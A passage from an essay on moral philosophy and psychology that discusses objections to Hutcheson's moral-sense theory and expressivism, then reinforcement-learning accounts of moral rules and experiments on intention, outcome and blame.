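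The problem is most serious for *expressivists*, who think that judging an act wrong is essentially disapproving of it. They want to explain moral thought by this attitude of disapproval. John McDowell objected, in a passage that Kauppinen quotes, that this explanation fails if nobody can identify the attitude without already using the moral concept.

Some expressivists try to identify moral disapproval by the part it plays in a person's life. Simon Blackburn described a ladder of attitudes. On the lowest rung, a person merely prefers that something not happen. Higher up, she prefers that other people share her preference, and higher still, she opposes those who do not. Blackburn thought that ethics begins somewhere around this point. Alexander Miller replied that someone who thinks murder is wrong wants others to disapprove of it *morally*, and would not be satisfied if they merely found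 it ugly. Blackburn would therefore have to use moral disapproval in his definition of moral disapproval.

Allan Gibbard proposed that to think an act wrong is to accept norms on which it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. To avoid circularity, he took guilt to be a feeling that does not involve the thought of having done wrong. Kauppinen objects that people might accept such norms for irrelevant reasons. He imagines Bill Clinton deciding, out of concern for his family, that he ought to feel guilty about his affair with Monica Lewinsky, so that he could show sincere contrition and mend things. Clinton might do this while still convinced that the affair was morally harmless.

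Kauppinen's solution is to identify moral disapproval by its causes. Sunburn, similarly, may look and feel like other burns, but it is sunburn because the sun caused it. Hume also identified moral approval by its cause, which he took to be considering a character apart from one's own interest. Kauppinen adds Smith's idea that the onlooker shares the gratitude or anger of the people affected. On Kauppinen's view, an attitude is moral only if it characteristically results from imagining how any informed and unbiased person would react in their place.

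Kauppinen illustrates this with an example about two friends, which he can describe without using the word "wrong". Paul helps John move house and drags John's new television up the stairs. When Paul moves, he asks John for help, but John would rather stay at home and watch the television. An onlooker has no personal reason to be angry with John, but she becomes angry by imagining herself in Paul's position. She may do so even if Paul good-naturedly shrugs it off. If Paul had never helped John and they were not close friends, she might feel sorry for Paul without disapproving of John.

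The reply works only if Paul's imagined anger is not itself moral. If he is angry because he thinks John has wronged him, the account still relies on the idea of wrongness. Kauppinen therefore limits the account to reactions that do not involve moral evaluation. This is plausible for a flash of temper at a slight, but less plausible for resentment of an ungrateful friend, which seems to include the thought that the friend owed something. "Unbiased" might also presuppose a moral idea, although one could explain it as giving no special weight to one's own position.

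Another difficulty is that people often condemn things in a fit of temper, or coldly by applying a rule, without imagining anyone's position. Kauppinen replies that these judgements count as moral because they depend on other judgements that people reach in the characteristic way, which involves imagining someone's position.

Another reply accepts the circularity but denies that it is harmful. *Neo-sentimentalists* think that to judge something shameful or admirable is to judge that a certain emotion is appropriate to it, an account also called a *fitting-attitude analysis*. Their main difficulty is to say what "appropriate" means. If an employer sacks anyone who doesn't find his jokes amusing, his staff have an excellent reason to be amused, but this doesn't make the jokes funny. Philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind.

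Tappolet (2011), in *Values and Emotions*, argues that an emotion is appropriate when it corresponds to the facts about value. Amusement at an employer's jokes, for example, is appropriate only if the jokes are funny, and the threat of being sacked for not laughing is irrelevant. This makes the account circular, because it also explains what is funny in terms of appropriate amusement. Tappolet argues that the circle is not vicious and that the account is still instructive if it is understood as an account of how people know about values. Someone who wonders whether she behaved shamefully can ask whether shame would fit what she did, and this may draw her attention to something she had overlooked. A person who had never felt shame would learn much less from asking this question.

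The circularity is therefore a problem only for those who try to explain moral judgement in non-moral terms. Those who believe in an irreducible moral disposition should expect definitions of moral disapproval to refer to wrongness. Those who want to construct approval from sympathy and learning have more need of Kauppinen's solution or a better one. But even if every attempt at a non-circular definition failed, this would be only weak evidence for a moral sense. Perhaps nobody can define "funny" without circularity either, and people may still build their sense of humour out of ordinary capacities.

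This objection concerns what a moral judgement is. It also matters for claims about what produces moral judgements, because someone who holds that disapproval produces them must be able to say which kind of disapproval she means. It leaves open what justifies a moral judgement. Kauppinen stresses that his theory explains what it is to *think* an act wrong, not which acts are wrong.

### Burnet's demand for a further test

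In 1725 the *London Journal* printed a favourable review of Hutcheson's *Inquiry*. Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman who followed Clarke in ethics, wrote in to object. Tilley records that the exchange lasted from April to December, with five letters from Burnet, who signed himself Philaretus, and three from Hutcheson, as Philanthropus. Burnet wanted "some further test" that would tell him whether his moral sense was right. Until he had one, he wrote, he could not enjoy the pleasure of approving without "a secret uneasiness". His worry leads to a dilemma:

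1. The moral sense approves of benevolence, and someone asks what shows that it is right to do so.
2. If the moral sense is the judge, it will pass its own test, but a moral sense that approved of malice would pass its own test too.
3. If something else is the judge, then that other thing is the real standard of right and wrong.
4. So either nothing independent supports the moral sense, or it is not the foundation of morality.

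Burnet thought that the real standard was reason. He argued that people who trace a moral claim back to a feeling have reached something unproven and uncertain, while those who trace it back to a principle of reason have reached something self-evident, from which they can demonstrate other claims as in mathematics. He still thought that people's moral feelings tend to agree with reason, because the Creator had designed them wisely.

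Other rationalists also looked for a standard prior to any feeling. Clarke made a parallel argument that if nothing were good or bad before there were laws, no law could be better than any other, and there would be no reason to make laws. The subtitle of Balguy's *The foundation of moral goodness* (1728), "a further inquiry into the original of our idea of virtue", echoes the title of Hutcheson's book.

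The philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn thought that moral-sense theorists had reversed cause and effect. She argued that people feel uneasy when they act against their conscience because they judge that they have broken an obligation, so the uneasiness cannot create the obligation. Boeker reports that Cockburn took Hutcheson's moral sense to be a "blind instinct", which acts by a kind of taste and without judgement. Cockburn was willing to speak of a moral sense if it meant a conscience that depends on the understanding.

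Richard Price's main work on ethics, *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals*, first appeared in 1758, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Price*. In it, Price described his opponents as tracing all moral approval to an implanted power different from reason. His own answer, in *How Do We Know What's Right?*, was that the understanding perceives right and wrong. He denied that a sense could examine, compare and evaluate sensations. If he was right, one feeling cannot test another, just as a person cannot use her hearing to judge whether to trust her eyes, but needs a faculty that can consider both.

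Hutcheson answered Burnet and Clarke in the *Illustrations* of 1728, before Cockburn and Price wrote about the moral sense. One of his replies was that it is a mistake to call the moral sense itself morally good or evil, just as it would be to call the sense of taste sweet or bitter. This is a fair reply to someone who asks whether the moral sense is virtuous. But Burnet had asked whether it was accurate, and that question does make sense. People can ask whether a thermometer is reliable even though measuring temperature does not make it hot or cold.

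A better reply was that reason can correct the moral sense without replacing it. In Hutcheson's example, a compassionate man sees someone punish a child and thinks it cruel. He then learns that the punishment does more good than harm, and he approves of it. He has used reason to learn a fact, but he still judges by the same moral sense. People also use reason to correct mistakes about colour and size, but no one concludes that these ideas come from reason. On this reply, Burnet can test the factual beliefs behind his approval, but he still has no test of whether he ought to approve of what does more good than harm.

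Hutcheson's strongest reply was to ask the rationalists for the truth that justifies pursuing the public good. If they answer that God pursues it, they have to explain why people should approve of agreeing with God. If the reason is that God is their benefactor, the rationalists have to explain why people should approve of agreeing with benefactors. The rationalists could instead point out that the happiness of a hundred people is greater than the happiness of one. Hutcheson thought this truth would not move someone who cares about nobody, just as the fact that a hundred stones are more than one would not make a man build a heap he does not want.

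Hutcheson was equally sceptical of Clarke, who held that some actions are fitting in the nature of things. Corn is fit for feeding people and arsenic for poisoning them, so an action's fitness for its end cannot make it good. The end itself must be good. But an ultimate end is not a means to anything further, so Hutcheson could not see what it would be fit for. He thought that if "fit" named a simple quality, people must perceive it by a sense.

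Smith agreed with him on this point, arguing in a passage quoted in Lander University's questions on Price that nothing can be agreeable for its own sake unless immediate sense and feeling make it so. A rationalist can answer that being agreeable is different from being right, and that she understands why the public good matters whether or not the thought pleases her. But she is then relying on a principle that she finds self-evident, and she cannot prove it to someone who does not. Bentham was in the same position when he conceded that he had no proof of the principle of utility.

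Hutcheson could therefore say that any basic faculty has to be taken on trust, including sight, reason and the moral sense. But his comparison with the other senses groups size and shape with colour and taste, which are harder to check. Someone who sees a tower as small from a distance can walk up to it and measure it, but when honey tastes sweet to nearly everyone, there is much less left to check. If virtue is like size, the moral sense might be wrong about it, and Burnet was right to want something to measure it with. If virtue is like sweetness, a person who approved of cruelty would have unusual tastes but would not be mistaken.

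Hutcheson came close to accepting this last conclusion. He imagined one man whose moral sense approves of benevolence and another whose moral sense approves of malice. Each would think the other's sense perverted. Hutcheson expected everyone to prefer the benevolent one, but admitted that this is because everyone's moral sense already approves of benevolence.

Hutcheson then looked for something that an observer with no moral sense could see. Such an observer might notice that the benevolent man enjoys helping others, who love him and help him in return, while the malicious man makes enemies by enjoying harm and doing it. Hutcheson compared this to having a taste for wholesome food, which is healthy without being sweet. He was now recommending the moral sense for its outcomes, although he had denied that assessing outcomes could produce approval on its own.

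Hutcheson thought this comparison showed that the benevolent sense is advantageous, but not that it is morally good. A benevolent observer would want everybody to have such a sense, a malicious one would want the opposite if he was safe himself, and one with no interest in mankind would not care. The comparison can also favour a bad moral sense. In a society of slave owners, a man who approved of kindness to other owners and felt nothing about the slaves would receive plenty of favours from the people able to give them.

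Some critics objected that if morality depends on how people's senses are made, God had no reason to give them one moral sense rather than another. Hutcheson replied that a benevolent God would choose the sense that makes people happy. People approve of this choice because they can see God's benevolence in it, but they approve by means of the moral sense that God chose for them. Hutcheson accepted this, and agreed that a being with no moral sense, looking on before mankind was created, would not have thought either choice morally better.

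This objection concerns justification alone. A complete account of how people acquired a moral sense, and of how it works, would not answer Burnet.

### Which objections remain damaging

Only Burnet's charge of circularity still damages Hutcheson's theory. The theory is not empty, though it explains less than Hume's. Hutcheson's appeal to benevolence avoids the circle Hume described, but leaves him without a convincing account of honesty. The circular definition of disapproval is a problem for people who want to explain moral judgement in non-moral terms, which Hutcheson did not try to do.

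Burnet's objection matters most when people agree about the facts. Suppose two onlookers know everything about the secret loan. One disapproves whenever somebody breaks an agreement, while the other disapproves only when somebody does more harm than good. Each approves of her own way of judging. Hutcheson could ask which disposition is more advantageous to the person who has it, but the answer would not show whether the borrower must repay.

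Rationalists and utilitarians cannot easily settle the matter either. Butler thought fraud was plainly wrong apart from its consequences, whereas Sidgwick, on reflection, did not find the duty to keep promises self-evident. A welfare calculation will satisfy the second onlooker, but the first already accepts the figures and still thinks the borrower must repay.

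## How learning from outcomes can produce moral rules

A person who condemns every broken agreement, even those that do more good than harm, may have learned to do so from the harm that broken agreements usually cause. Gay and Hartley proposed something like this in the eighteenth century, but they could not say how fast an association grows or how strong it becomes. Greene (2017) reports in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that the psychologists Cushman and Crockett independently suggested a more exact mechanism in 2013, borrowed from research on how animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. They proposed that the feeling that one must not push a man off a bridge comes largely from a value the brain has stored for the act of pushing.

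### Stored values and predictions

Suppose a rat turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. If its learning is model-free, turning right in the red room now feels good, and the rat will want to do it again without knowing what lies beyond the door. Reaching the red room also starts to feel good. If the rat gets there by turning left in a blue room, that turn starts to feel good too. Greene explains that a rat can learn a long route this way, as a chain of habits. A model-based learner, like the rat in Railton's comparison, instead uses a map of the whole maze. Building and searching a map takes more effort, but the rat can change its route as soon as someone blocks a passage or moves the cheese.

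Experimenters can tell the two kinds of learning apart by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it no longer wants the food, and put it back by the lever. Sometimes the rat keeps pressing, because pressing has acquired a value of its own.

Model-free learning uses *prediction error*, the difference between the result that a learner gets and the result it expected. A simple version of the rule is:

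Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of an action, and r is how good or bad the latest result was. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one result changes Q. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old Q.

Suppose a small child pushes other children three times, and each time the result is bad enough to count as −10. The stored value starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.3. These figures are invented, but they show how the rule works:

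| Push | Value before | Prediction error (r − Q) | Change (0.3 × error) | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | −7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Third | −5.1 | −4.9 | −1.47 | −6.57 |

The value changes less each time because the child is less surprised. More results of −10 would bring it closer to −10. The child does not have to remember any of the three occasions. The feeling also does not vanish after one harmless push, since a fourth push with a result of 0 would only raise the value to −4.6.

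Years later, she is standing on the footbridge beside the large man. If she counts each death as −10, she predicts a result of −10 if she pushes him and −50 if she does nothing. Model-based prediction therefore favours pushing by 40. But the value stored for pushing is still −6.57, which doesn't depend on the five people on the track. Pushing feels wrong to her even though she knows that it would save them. Flipping the switch doesn't feel wrong in this way, because people have rarely cried when she flipped switches in the past.

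Crockett compares the systems to experts who each vote for an action. Models of this kind add up the values, and the action with the higher total is more likely to be chosen. The total for pushing is −10 − 6.57 = −16.57, which is better than the −50 for refusing. The stored value would have to count more than six times as heavily to make refusal more likely than pushing. The proposal can explain why people feel torn on the footbridge, but because it does not specify how heavily the stored value counts, it cannot predict what a particular person will decide without further measurements.

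The mechanism fits the secret loan well. Secrecy removes the anger and shame that usually follow a default, but it doesn't change the stored value of defaulting, so the borrower still feels that she must repay.

### The trapdoor

Stored values do not explain every difference between the trolley dilemmas. Suppose the bystander can flip a switch that opens a trapdoor and drops the large man in front of the trolley. People are more willing to do this than to push him, as the proposal predicts. But they still judge it worse than flipping a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing. The bystander flips a switch in both cases, so the action's stored value should be about the same.

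Crockett suggests that people tend to stop following a chain of consequences when they reach something terrible. She calls this *pruning*, and attributes it to the same reflex-like system that makes people hold back from acting. Suppose that saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, and pruning halves the weight of the death and of everything that depends on it:

- Side track: 5 − ½ × 1 = 4.5
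- Trapdoor: ½ × (5 − 1) = 2

If the trolley is diverted onto the side track, the five would be safe even if the man were not there, so their rescue counts fully. If the trapdoor is used, they survive only because his body stops the trolley, so their rescue counts half as much. Diverting the trolley therefore seems better than using the trapdoor, although the same people live and die in both cases.

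People generally judge killing as a means more harshly than killing as a side effect, and defenders of universal moral grammar take this as evidence of a moral faculty. Pruning would explain these judgements without such a faculty. But Crockett designed her explanation to fit a pattern researchers had already found, so it needs an independent test.

Greene once suggested that people have an innate response specifically to causing harm up close. Cushman and Crockett persuaded him that the response is mostly learned, and that any genetic influences probably work through general systems.

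### Where the −10 comes from

The update rule shows how a bad result can make an action feel bad, but not what makes the result bad. For a child who pushes someone, Crockett mentions punishment, the victim's distress and warnings from adults.

A child punished for pushing needs no moral faculty to dislike the punishment. But the parent who punishes her already objects to pushing, and that attitude still needs an explanation. Hume would answer that earlier generations learned from experience which conduct ruins a society. The child may also learn the wrong lesson from punishment. Model-free learning stores values for actions in particular situations, so she might learn only that pushing is bad when an adult is in the room.

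The victim's distress can teach the child not to push only if she finds it unpleasant. Her displeasure is close to sympathy in Hume's sense, which is not a moral disposition. If a bully enjoys his victims' tears, so that each push has a result of +10, the same three steps raise his stored value for pushing to +6.57. The learning rule works equally well for him, so it cannot by itself explain why most people come to disapprove of cruelty.

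An older child may also feel guilty. If the −10 comes from her guilt, she is already judging her own conduct before the value changes. In that case, model-free learning explains how a moral judgement becomes a habit, but not how she came to make it.

Crockett suggests that people can also acquire values for violent acts they have never performed, either by watching what happens to others who perform them or by imagining the consequences and storing a value for the act as if they had experienced those consequences. This helps to explain why someone who has never pushed anyone off a bridge recoils from doing so. But the explanation also requires that people respond to the suffering they imagine.

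Moral disapproval requires more than a negative value. A child who burns her hand on a stove will learn to assign a negative value to touching it, without thinking that touching it is morally wrong. Hume's common point of view or Smith's impartial spectator might supply what is missing.

### Harmless acts that feel bad to perform

If people store values for actions, some actions should feel bad even when everyone knows they are harmless. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this by asking participants to carry out pretend attacks, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. The participants knew nobody would get hurt. The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion.

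In *Simulating Murder*, participants' blood vessels narrowed more when they performed the pretend attacks than when they watched someone else perform them or did harmless actions that took the same physical effort. If participants had reacted only to the thought of an injury, watching should have affected them about as much as acting. They seem to have been averse to performing the action itself.

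We would expect this if people store values for actions, but it does not show that they learned those values, because a fixed reflex against attacking people might have the same effect. The participants also carried out the pretend attacks, presumably without thinking they were doing anything wrong. A person can therefore feel an aversion without making the corresponding moral judgement.

Participants whose blood vessels reacted more strongly were also less willing to endorse harming someone in a moral dilemma. To find the source of such reluctance, Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked people how upset they would be by harmless but unpleasant acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by seeing others get hurt, for example in a fall down the stairs. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted whether people would condemn harming one person to save others, while aversion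 to seeing people suffer predicted it weakly or not at all.

This seems to count against the view that people condemn such harm because they share the victim's pain. But in a trolley dilemma, people will suffer whatever the bystander does. Someone who hates to see suffering has reason both to spare the man on the bridge and to save the five, so her aversion may not predict her answer. The correlation with aversion to acts could also arise because people who think stabbing is especially wrong dislike pretending to stab someone for that reason.

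### Learning to spare a stranger pain

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) compared how people learn to protect themselves with how they learn to protect a stranger. The researchers analysed 9,792 choices by 36 participants, who were trying to avoid moderately painful electric shocks to themselves in some blocks and to the stranger in others. At the end, the researchers delivered a tenth of the shocks each person had accumulated.

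In each round, participants first chose one of two pictures. Each picture led to its usual coloured zone about 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other picture's zone. There, participants chose between two more pictures, and either a shock followed or nothing happened. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures changed gradually, so participants had to keep learning.

A person's choice after an unusual move shows how they are learning. Suppose picture A usually leads to the blue zone, but this time it leads to the yellow zone and a shock. A model-free learner will tend to avoid A because the shock came after choosing it. A model-based learner will tend to choose A again because the shock came from the yellow zone, and A is the best way to avoid that zone.

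Participants used both model-based and model-free learning. The researchers estimated the balance on a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). The average was 0.55 when participants were protecting themselves and 0.45 when they were protecting the stranger. The difference arose mainly because they were quicker to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger. This did not spare the stranger any pain, since the number of shocks was about the same in both conditions. In computer simulations, purely model-free and purely model-based learners also did equally well.

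Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may automatically avoid actions that have harmed others. Alternatively, people may make less effort for a stranger, and so rely less on model-based learning, which takes more effort. The researchers think this unlikely, because participants treated themselves and the stranger alike after rounds without a shock, and took equally long to choose for both, but they do not claim to rule it out. The difference was also modest and the study had 36 participants, so the result needs replication.

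The study also found that participants who more strongly rejected harming an innocent person to help several others tended to be more model-free when choosing for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37). This fits the proposal that such prohibitions come from stored values.

Another result fits the theory less well. Participants judged how wrong 23 harmful acts were. Some caused more suffering, while others felt worse to perform. The theory links model-free learning to the unpleasantness of performing an act, but the judgements of participants who showed more signs of model-free learning depended more on the amount of suffering. Lockwood and colleagues point out that model-free learning responds directly to recent outcomes. It may therefore be too simple to associate model-free learning with moral rules and model-based learning with concern for consequences.

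### Learning when to follow a rule

Someone who tells a white lie and sees it end badly may learn to avoid white lies. She may also become less willing to break other rules when she expects a benefit. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) call this broader learning *metacognitive*, because it concerns how to decide as well as what to do.

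They tested the idea in four experiments with 2,328 participants, almost all in Britain. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold is blocking the only ladder. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the people below escape. In another, a vet who develops vaccines by experimenting on animals considers leaving the job, although the research could save many more animals than it harms. Here the rule favours taking action, by leaving.

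After each choice, participants read what happened. For a randomly chosen group, cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well and following the rule turned out badly. On the ferry, pushing the man saved the other passengers, and everyone drowned if he was left there. For the other group, the outcomes were reversed. If they pushed the man, his foot caught the ladder and pulled it down, so nobody escaped, but if they left him alone, he soon fell off by himself and the others climbed to safety. Participants rated each outcome from −100 (extremely bad) to 100 (extremely good).

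Experiment 1 divided its 387 participants by which kind of choice turned out well. In the group where cost–benefit reasoning turned out well, the share choosing it rose from 51.8 per cent on the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent on the last. In the group where following rules turned out well, that share fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent. So learning from outcomes can make people rely either more or less on rules. But on the last dilemma, almost a third of the first group still followed the rule, although it had turned out badly every time they had tried it.

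Participants' judgements changed less than their choices did. Before choosing, they rated how morally right the proposed action was. In Experiment 1 these ratings shifted significantly only in the group for whom cost–benefit reasoning succeeded, and in Experiment 2 they did not shift significantly in either group. A combined analysis, however, found an overall effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people may have rated the act apart from its consequences. If so, they learned which choice worked better without changing their minds about which acts were right.

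### What the participants learned

To find out what participants were learning, the researchers compared several mathematical models. One is a version of the update rule that stores a value for each way of deciding. Suppose someone uses cost–benefit reasoning and rates the outcome 80, which the model converts to 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of cost–benefit reasoning rises from 0 to 0.24, while the value of following rules stays at 0. The probability of using cost–benefit reasoning next time is then:

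p = e^(τ × 0.24) / (e^(τ × 0.24) + e^(τ × 0))

The number τ controls how closely choices follow the stored values. If it is 5, the probability is about 77 per cent.

In a model-based version, people estimate how often cost–benefit reasoning and following rules each lead to a good outcome. Suppose someone starts out as if she had seen two good and two bad results from each. After three more good results from cost–benefit reasoning, she puts its chance of success at 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and leaves the chance for following rules at 50 per cent. In other models, people learn only whether it is better to act or to hold back, or they learn nothing.

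The researchers fitted these models to the choices in Experiments 2 to 4. The table gives the estimated share of participants for whom metacognitive learning was the best explanation:

| Experiment | Participants | When cost–benefit reasoning succeeded | When rules succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 89.4% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 834 | 92.5% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 727 | 85.5% | 41.9% |

When following moral rules led to good outcomes, most participants seem to have learned whether to act or hold back. Maier and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. Cost–benefit reasoning is a single method that applies to every dilemma, whereas there are many moral rules. Learning that telling the truth leads to good outcomes, for example, does not teach someone whether to push a man off a ladder.

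Most of the metacognitive learning appeared to be model-based. In Experiment 2, the researchers looked for changes in stored values by asking participants to imagine firing a prop gun at someone in a play. If breaking rules had acquired a negative value, the group for whom following rules had succeeded should have found this more upsetting, but the two groups felt much the same. The test may have been too weak, since 13 written dilemmas are unlikely to change an aversion that people have had for years. Still, the experiments give more support to the general claim that people learn moral strategies from outcomes than to the mechanism Cushman and Crockett proposed.

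### How far the learning spread

After the dilemmas in Experiment 1, participants answered questions about harming some people for the greater good. Those who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed were more favourable to such harm, by about half a standard deviation. The same difference appeared in Experiments 2 and 3.

The researchers then tested whether what participants had learned affected their decisions about real money. In Experiment 2, participants divided £200 between two charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to develop vaccines faster. The other supports conventional medical research. Participants who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, while the others gave it £86.73, a barely significant difference. Experiment 3 had more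 than twice as many participants and three donation decisions, but there was no significant effect on donations across the whole sample. The effect did appear among participants whose choices gave strong evidence of metacognitive learning.

In Experiment 4, the researchers tried to rule out the possibility that participants were simply trying to please them. They presented the questions and donations as a separate study by researchers at another university, which participants took part in about two hours after the dilemmas, on average. The effects appeared again among metacognitive learners, the only group for whom the researchers had planned the test. Nobody yet knows whether the effects last for days or years.

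### The evaluator in the experiment

Maier and colleagues conclude that "everyone might be a consequentialist learner", including people who insist on rules whatever the consequences. They estimate that at most about 5 per cent of people are strict deontologists, because the models without learning were the best explanation for only about that share of participants.

A person can judge some acts by their outcomes and still hold that others are always wrong. For example, she may believe that killing is always wrong but that buying stolen financial records is acceptable if it helps to convict enough tax evaders. She can learn from the outcomes of such purchases without giving up her rule against killing. Even someone who learned that rule from outcomes may now think it holds for another reason.

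The experiments also depend on participants already being able to tell good outcomes from bad ones. In the models, the reward is the participant's own moral evaluation. To learn from the ferry dilemma, a participant must already think it better for one man to die than for everyone to drown. She may learn from the dilemmas which way of deciding leads to results she approves of, but this does not explain why she approves of them. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address how people decide which outcomes are good.

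Utilitarians can explain this evaluation as a rough welfare calculation, Hutcheson could attribute it to a moral sense, and Hume could trace it to sympathy with the passengers. The experiments do not favour any of these explanations, because the researchers wrote the good outcomes to seem good to almost anyone. But they do support the limited claim that people may come to rely on rules because following them has led to results they already valued.

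### Railton and Greene on trusting learned intuitions

Railton argued in 2014 that moral intuitions deserve more trust than many psychologists give them, because they can reflect a lifetime of experience. His example, which Greene retells, is a defence lawyer with strong evidence who senses that she is losing the jury. Her feeling is neither a reflex nor a fixed habit, though she cannot say exactly what is wrong. She drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins.

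Greene agrees that learning can produce intelligent intuitions, and he describes the dispute as one of emphasis. He thinks good intuitions require experience that resembles the cases the learner will judge, and feedback that rewards what is worth pursuing. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on a frozen lake in Manitoba. Even wide experience will not help her if her instructor praises her for catching the wrong fish.

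Greene thinks feedback is often bad when groups disagree. People may learn to hold the opinions their own group rewards, for example about abortion or climate change. He gives Railton's story another ending, in which the prosecutor understands the jury even better than the defence lawyer does. The prosecutor subtly appeals to the jurors' racial prejudice, and they convict an innocent man. His intuitions are just as sophisticated as the defence lawyer's. Railton accepts that narrow or biased experience produces biased intuitions, but Greene thinks this deserves much more attention.

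When moral intuitions conflict, some of them must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show how many. Greene also argues that at least half must be wrong. This is true when two people contradict each other, but if nine people disagree with one, the nine may all be right.

The other problem is that experience may be a poor guide to unusual cases. Pushing people usually does harm, but on the footbridge it would save lives. Greene compares people who trust their intuitions about such cases to the rat that keeps pressing the lever when it is no longer hungry. He imagines one rat explaining that it presses from duty, and another saying that any rat of good character would press. A third notices that pressing does no good and stops, although stopping feels uncomfortable. Greene thinks that hard moral problems call for the third rat's kind of thinking, which is model-based, and that this need makes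 consequentialism more attractive.

Railton has evidence that intuitions about pushing are more flexible than the comparison suggests. In one of his cases, someone saves a busload of people by pushing an innocent person into a terrorist who is carrying a bomb. The innocent person dies, but when Railton informally asked people about the case, most approved. Greene replies that they may still have felt an aversion to pushing and found it easier to overrule in this case.

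Model-based thinking does not avoid the problem of bad feedback either. Greene's own example is a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot detect. A map of the maze will only help it find the food. Similarly, a person who predicts consequences perfectly can still value the wrong ones, and consequentialists need some way to tell which consequences are good.

The borrower in the secret loan is in an unusual situation, but most of her experience is with ordinary loans. On Greene's argument, her feeling that she must repay may be a habit that no longer serves its purpose. But the rat had no reason to press the lever except to get food. To treat her feeling the same way, Greene has to assume that the only reason to repay a loan is the good that repaying does, which Butler and other opponents of utilitarianism deny.

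## Where people's judgements depart from expected outcomes

Most people's verdict on the secret loan would probably conflict with a welfare calculation. Psychologists have found similar mismatches between verdicts and outcomes in experiments on failed attempts, accidents, harmless taboo violations and acts that do damage only if many people perform them. These results challenge *outcome theorists*, who think people reach their verdicts by assessing outcomes.

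### Failed attempts and accidents

Suppose that Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. She may believe that it is sugar or that it is poison, and in either case she may be wrong. This story, which appears in *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, lets researchers separate what a person means to do from what she causes. In *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome*, participants read stories with the same four combinations and rated how permissible each act was. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers for more permissible acts:

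| | No harm results | Harm results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent means no harm | 5.86 | 3.48 |
| The agent means harm | 2.32 | 1.29 |

Participants judged a failed attempt to harm someone less permissible than an accident that did harm someone. Their judgements therefore did not depend only on the actual outcomes.

An outcome theorist can reply that people judge an act by what the agent could expect to happen. If a death counts as −100 and Grace is 90 per cent sure that the powder is poison, the expected outcome is −90, even if her friend drinks sugar. If she thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance of poison, the expected outcome is −0.1, even if her friend dies. This explains why a failed attempt seems worse than an accident, but not why participants rated accidents so far below harmless acts, since the agent expected no harm in either case.

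Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested whether people use different information for different kinds of moral judgement. He gave eight short stories to each of 640 volunteers. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either thinks that the heat will burn it or doesn't. The metal then burns her partner, or her partner happens to let go in time. Some volunteers rated how wrong Jenny's behaviour was. Others rated whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained:

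| Judgement | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Actual harm had little effect on ratings of wrongness and permissibility but considerably affected blame and punishment. The exact figures depend on the stories, and actual harm affected permissibility much more in *Temporal Dynamics*.

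The large effect of belief fits the outcome theorist's reply, because expected outcomes depend on what the agent believes. In Cushman's example, someone who serves her guest a cake she believes is poisonous does wrong, even if she has no wish to hurt him. She does nothing wrong if she hopes the cake is poisonous but doesn't believe at all that it is.

Jenny's desire also affected people's judgements, although wanting to burn someone doesn't make a burn more likely once she has decided to weld. Outcome theorists can reply that her desire is a clue to how she will behave in future. People seem to judge character separately from acts, according to a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*. In one study, participants thought badly of a person who wanted to kill someone to save others, even when they thought the killing was right. But Cushman asked his participants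 how wrong Jenny's behaviour was, so the reply works only if their opinion of her character affected their answers.

Expected outcomes also fail to explain why people blame someone more when harm actually occurs. Cushman imagines two men, Hal and Peter, who drive home drunk and skid on the snow. Hal hits a tree, and Peter kills a girl. Under Massachusetts law at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison, though both had taken the same risk. An outcome theorist might say that people consider expected outcomes when they judge wrongness and actual outcomes when they assign blame.

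Another of Cushman's experiments counts against this. He changed the stories in which nobody got hurt, so that Jenny's partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Participants blamed Jenny less in this version than when her partner escaped unhurt, even though the outcome was worse overall. Her attempt has the same expected outcome in both versions, and she causes no injury in either.

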